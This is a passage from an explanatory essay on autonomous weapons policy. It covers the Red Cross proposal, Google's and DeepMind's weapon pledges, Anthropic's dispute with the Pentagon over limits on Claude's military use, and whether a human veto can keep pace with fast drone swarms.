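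Negotiators also need a better standard than the ones armies use now. According to an article in The Cove, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with clear human responsibility. These phrases, like the American one, are easy to agree on because each government can decide for itself what is appropriate.

The Geneva decision has no effect yet on the 12 drones. The existing legal duties to verify targets and spare civilians still apply. Under them, the attack could be lawful on a stretch of front that civilians have left and unlawful on a busy suburban road. The experts' 2025 working draft suggested limits on targets, duration and area. If the final text keeps them, governments will still have to decide whether 2 km and one hour are too much.

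### The Red Cross would ban some weapons and restrict the rest

Three days before the Geneva decision, the International Committee of the Red Cross warned governments in a statement, ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), that they must act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. It had set out its own proposal in 2021. This would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon:

- **Unpredictable weapons**, whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
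- **Weapons that target people**, even if the people are enemy soldiers.

The Red Cross would allow armies to use other autonomous weapons within limits. The targets would have to be military by nature, such as tanks, and no civilians or civilian property could be present. The Red Cross would also restrict the area, duration and number of attacks, and would require a person to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time.

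The proposal gives much more guidance about the 12 drones than the American directive does. It could permit them to attack tanks in an empty, well-watched area. It would rule out ordinary trucks, which become military targets only because of how they are used, so it would have excluded the white pickups in Florida. The drones also couldn't chase soldiers who jumped out of a vehicle, because that would mean targeting people.

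Some questions would remain. The tank has a crew, so attacking it will probably kill people even though the drones select the machine. The Red Cross treats a tank as an object. This distinction is workable, but it won't satisfy anyone who agrees with Peter Asaro that a person must judge each killing. The proposal also doesn't set a maximum in minutes or kilometres. And it requires that a person can switch the weapon off in time, which is hard under jamming unless the drones stop attacking whenever they lose the link.

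A ban on unpredictable weapons could affect learned policies more than programmed ones. Nobody can predict every move of a network like AlphaStar's, which sometimes won by doing things that people hadn't thought of. An army might reasonably reply that it doesn't need to predict a drone's route if it can predict what the drone will attack. It could let the learned policy control movement and use a tested, programmed rule to limit the targets. Even then, the army would have to show that the recognition software behaved predictably outside the places where it was tested.

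The United States objects that such bans may rule out weapons that would reduce civilian harm. But the Red Cross rule is easier to check than a promise of accuracy, and it doesn't depend on software recognising surrender, which nobody has shown it can do reliably in combat.

### What the companies promised

When AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in October 2019, the BBC asked David Silver, a senior DeepMind researcher on the project, about military uses. Silver replied that saying AlphaStar had a military use meant no more than saying a chess program could one day lead to one. In 2018, DeepMind had signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons.

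Silver was right about the finished agent, but the comparison with chess understated the interest in how DeepMind had trained it. Within two years, the German team behind ReLeGs was using AlphaStar's techniques. The team didn't need DeepMind's help, because DeepMind had published its methods. DeepMind's pledge covered only its own conduct and could not prevent armies from using those methods.

Google, which owns DeepMind, made a broader promise in June 2018. Thousands of its employees had protested against its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video for the Pentagon. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles under which the company would not build weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. He also wrote that Google would continue to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

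Google removed the ban in February 2025. In a post explaining the new principles, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, cited global competition for leadership in AI. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that supports national security. In the revised principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but doesn't rule out weapons.

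Google's old promise would have barred it from building the swarm in the hypothetical attack. Its new principles leave the matter unclear, because a person does oversee the drones in some sense. Google's employees got the company to withdraw from Maven, as they had intended, but the Pentagon continued the project. Palantir took over much of the work, and the project led to the Maven Smart System, which American forces used on the day of the Minab strike.

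### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic set narrower limits than Google once had. It would supply its Claude models for military work but would not let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a February 2026 statement that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence.

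In January the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its two safeguards. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar military contractors from working with it.

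Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, had explained the Pentagon's concern that forces relying on a model might find in an emergency that its maker wouldn't let them use it. This concern is serious, because voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive, and few people would want a supplier to make decisions in the middle of a battle. It is less convincing as an answer to Amodei's claim about reliability. A manufacturer that thinks its brakes will fail at 200 km/h has good reason to refuse to sell them for a racing car, even if racing is legal.

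Trump's June memorandum made the Pentagon's position general policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, but allows waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

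Anthropic's condition would have prevented Claude from choosing vehicles for the 12 drones without human approval. It probably wouldn't have affected a swarm that used other recognition software. It also didn't apply to the Minab strike the day after Trump's order if people made the final decisions.

### Does a human veto lose to a faster enemy?

The main military objection to all these limits is that an enemy may not accept them. The Pentagon's January strategy treats "speed wins" as a decisive variable, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), and requires monthly reports on how fast its leading AI projects are moving. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Russian state agency's account of Western press reports, states that the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine foresees a possible move from people starting an attack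 to AI starting one under human control. The reported reasons are that future wars may be too fast for people and that rivals are making progress in AI.

This objection is strongest when drones close in faster than an operator can approve an attack. If two groups of drones spot each other 500 metres apart and approach at a combined 100 metres per second, they meet in five seconds. If one side needs six seconds for an operator's approval, its drones can't fire before the enemy reaches them.

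Incoming weapons are machines, and the US directive already makes it easier to field supervised weapons that defend vehicles, ships and bases against them. The Red Cross proposal could also permit these defences. The case for fast machine decisions is much weaker when the target is a truck that will still be on the same road in a minute. Mobile missile launchers fall somewhere in between. An army could therefore allow such decisions against incoming weapons without allowing them against every other target.

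The usual reply to the objection is that speed also spreads errors. If a swarm makes r attacks a minute, a share p of them are wrong, and it takes t minutes for someone to notice and stop it, the average number of mistaken attacks is

r × p × t

If the swarm makes two attacks a minute, one in 20 attacks is mistaken and the operator takes ten minutes to notice the problem, the swarm will make one mistaken attack on average in that time. At 20 attacks a minute, it will make ten. To keep the average at one, the operator would have to notice within a minute, which automation bias makes unlikely.

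A limit on the number of attacks works better here than a faster veto. If each of the 12 drones can strike only once, they will make 0.6 mistaken attacks on average at the same error rate, even if nobody notices the mistakes. The limit also works under jamming, because each drone can carry it in its own software. It addresses part of the military objection because it doesn't slow down any single attack. However, an army facing a large assault might run out of permitted attacks.

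Gallego warns that an enemy unable to match a machine's speed may try to deceive it, for example by making a school bus look like a military vehicle to its sensors. A fast weapon will then attack the wrong target, as the enemy intended, before a person can look at it.

The danger grows when both sides respond at machine speed. Scharre has warned of a "flash war", comparing it to the crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices sharply down and back up within about half an hour. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices fall too fast. No equivalent authority can halt two opposing armies, so each would have to build pauses into its own weapons and accept the risk that its enemy had not.
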